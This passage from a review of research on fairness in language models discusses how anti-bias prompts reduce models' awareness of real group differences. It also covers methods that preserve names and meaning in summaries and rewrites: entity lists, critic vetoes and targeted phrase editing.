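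Wang and colleagues tried four anti-bias prompts on three of their larger models. One, taken from Ganguli and colleagues' 2023 experiment, asked for an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes. Another told the model to answer as if it had never seen protected characteristics, such as race or sex. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. It fell most on the questions about values, but the results on facts are more worrying. Some models correctly answered at first that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to be fair, they answered that neither men nor women were.

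The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could reasonably claim asylum in the United States. Wang and colleagues suggest that the prompts made the models less likely to deny asylum to both groups, so the models more often picked one.

Most fairness tests would have missed these errors. A model that ignores differences between groups could pass 32 of the 37 earlier tests that Wang and colleagues reviewed. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on the established tests but rarely reached 0.75 on the new ones.

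Newer models have the same problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the four question sets about values on ten models. They let each model answer, then added the sentence about being unbiased and asked again. Difference awareness fell in 37 of the 40 combinations of model and set. Simply asking twice, which was tested as a control, probably doesn't explain the drop, although the published table seems to have swapped the labels of this control and another prompt.

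GPT-5.6 Luna's answers about extra help for underrepresented groups are the clearest example of what happened. The middle column of figures is calculated from the other two.

| Prompt | Correct where groups differ (%) | Correct where they don't (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.8 | 44.0 | 60.4 |
| Told to be unbiased | 4.8 | 100.0 | 52.4 |
| Asked first whether group matters | 89.7 | 14.0 | 51.9 |

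With the instruction, the model recommended treating the groups the same almost every time, which was right for half of the questions. The "right" answers reflect a view about affirmative action, and someone who rejects affirmative action would see the change as an improvement. The table is therefore better evidence that the instruction pushes models toward equal treatment than that it makes them less fair. Zhang and colleagues also allowed only one token per answer, so the models could not reason before answering.

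The last row shows Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, in which the model first decides whether group membership is relevant to the question and then answers. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations, but GPT-5.6 Luna decided that membership was relevant in 97 per cent of the questions about extra help, in effect replacing one blanket rule with another. When the researchers supplied the correct decision, its overall accuracy rose to 85.9 per cent, so the hard part is recognising when group membership is relevant.

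Wang and colleagues found the same limit with prompts that encouraged models to notice differences. The prompts raised difference awareness on the questions about values but usually lowered contextual awareness. The over-correction in Ganguli and colleagues' law school test had already suggested that it is hard to get the right amount of change from a general instruction.

### Putting names in the prompt

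If a balance instruction makes a model leave out names, a developer can list them in the prompt. In *NewsLensAI*, Maheshwari, Taploo and KhudaBukhsh (2026) used software to find the people, organisations, places and dates in an article, then added them to the prompt as "Important Entities". They also added distinctive terms, such as the names of laws. Both the baseline prompt and the new one asked for a concise, factual and unbiased summary, so the experiment tests the effect of adding the list to a balance instruction. The table shows the results for Llama 3 on 1,500 articles.

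| Measure | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Entity overlap | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Articles whose political label changed | 41.3% | 26.7% |
| Summaries that kept the article's sentiment | 60.2% | 66.1% |

The list also cut the number of invented entities by about 60 per cent. The better match in sentiment is encouraging because the FairNews prompts all had little effect on sentiment toward people.

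It is less clear that the summaries contained more of the sources' names. Maheshwari and colleagues give no formula for entity overlap, and a concise summary is unlikely to keep 93 per cent of an article's names. The figure may instead be the share of names in the summary that also appear in the article, which would measure accuracy rather than coverage. Each summary had only one source, so there were no competing sides to balance. The researchers report Gemini 1.5's scores only with the list, so their results don't show how much the list helped that model. They also didn't have people rate the summaries.

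For several articles, a list of the most frequent names would include the governor but leave out Lee Park, who appears in only one. Taking the two or three main speakers from each article would give every side some names, and would be easy to test on FairNews.

### Giving meaning a veto

A critic can also check for losses after the model has written a draft. In *AMEND*, Wang (2026) describes a system for removing insults from sentences without changing what they say. One model writes three versions: a minimal edit, a calmer rewrite and a fuller paraphrase. Three critics then score each version, one for toxicity, one for meaning and one for fluency. The critic for meaning checks whether each version keeps the source's names, facts and details such as "not" and "might".

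The program rejects any version that scores below 0.72 for meaning or 0.70 for fluency. It ranks the rest by a weighted sum, where T is toxicity, S is preserved meaning and F is fluency:

U = 0.55 × (1 − T) + 0.30 × S + 0.15 × F

The order of these steps matters. Suppose one version changes the subject completely and scores T = 0, S = 0.2 and F = 1, for a total of 0.76. A faithful version that is still a little rude scores T = 0.4, S = 0.9 and F = 0.9, for a total of 0.735. The first version has the higher weighted sum, but it is rejected because it falls below the meaning threshold.

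Wang tested the system on 100 sentences, with Qwen 3.5 4B as both writer and critic. When the system chose among three versions and made at most one repair, 87.7 per cent of the outputs contained no listed toxic words, compared with 81.7 per cent for an earlier design that allowed up to three rounds. Word overlap with the original sentence also rose slightly, from 0.794 to 0.807, so the text became cleaner without losing more content. The shorter process made 28 per cent fewer calls to the model.

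Wang did not test the same system without the thresholds, so these figures don't show how much the veto contributed. Wang also did not count names separately. That would matter in a news summary, because losing one name out of ten might barely change a general score for meaning. A developer could instead set a rule for names, for example that a revision may not remove any speaker identified in the first draft.

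### Editing only the biased words

A tool that rewrites a finished text leaves the parts it does not edit intact. *UnBias-Plus* marks biased phrases, explains each one and suggests a neutral replacement. Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026) trained two models for it and tested them on 350 samples of news text, half of them biased. GPT-4o mini scored the quality of the edits.

| Measure | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3.5 4B |
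|---|---|---|
| Bias removed | 60.6% | 57.5% |
| Biased words found | 71% | 85% |
| Overlap with original (ROUGE-L, 0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Length compared with original | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Invented content | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| Avoids needless edits (1 to 5) | 4.44 | 3.97 |

The rewrites were almost exactly as long as the originals, so the models did not remove bias just by deleting text. They added some unsupported material, though. The 4B model found more of the biased words but also made more needless edits and invented more material. A user would not see this trade-off from a bias score alone.

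Radwan and colleagues do not report how many names survived, and names can be lost even when the length stays the same. The tool also relies on models trained for the task, although its software can work with others. For news summaries, a developer could use the baseline prompt to write an ordinary summary, then use this approach to change only the loaded phrases, and compare the names before and after. That would preserve the baseline's names, but it could not restore Schiff or Park if the first draft had left them out.
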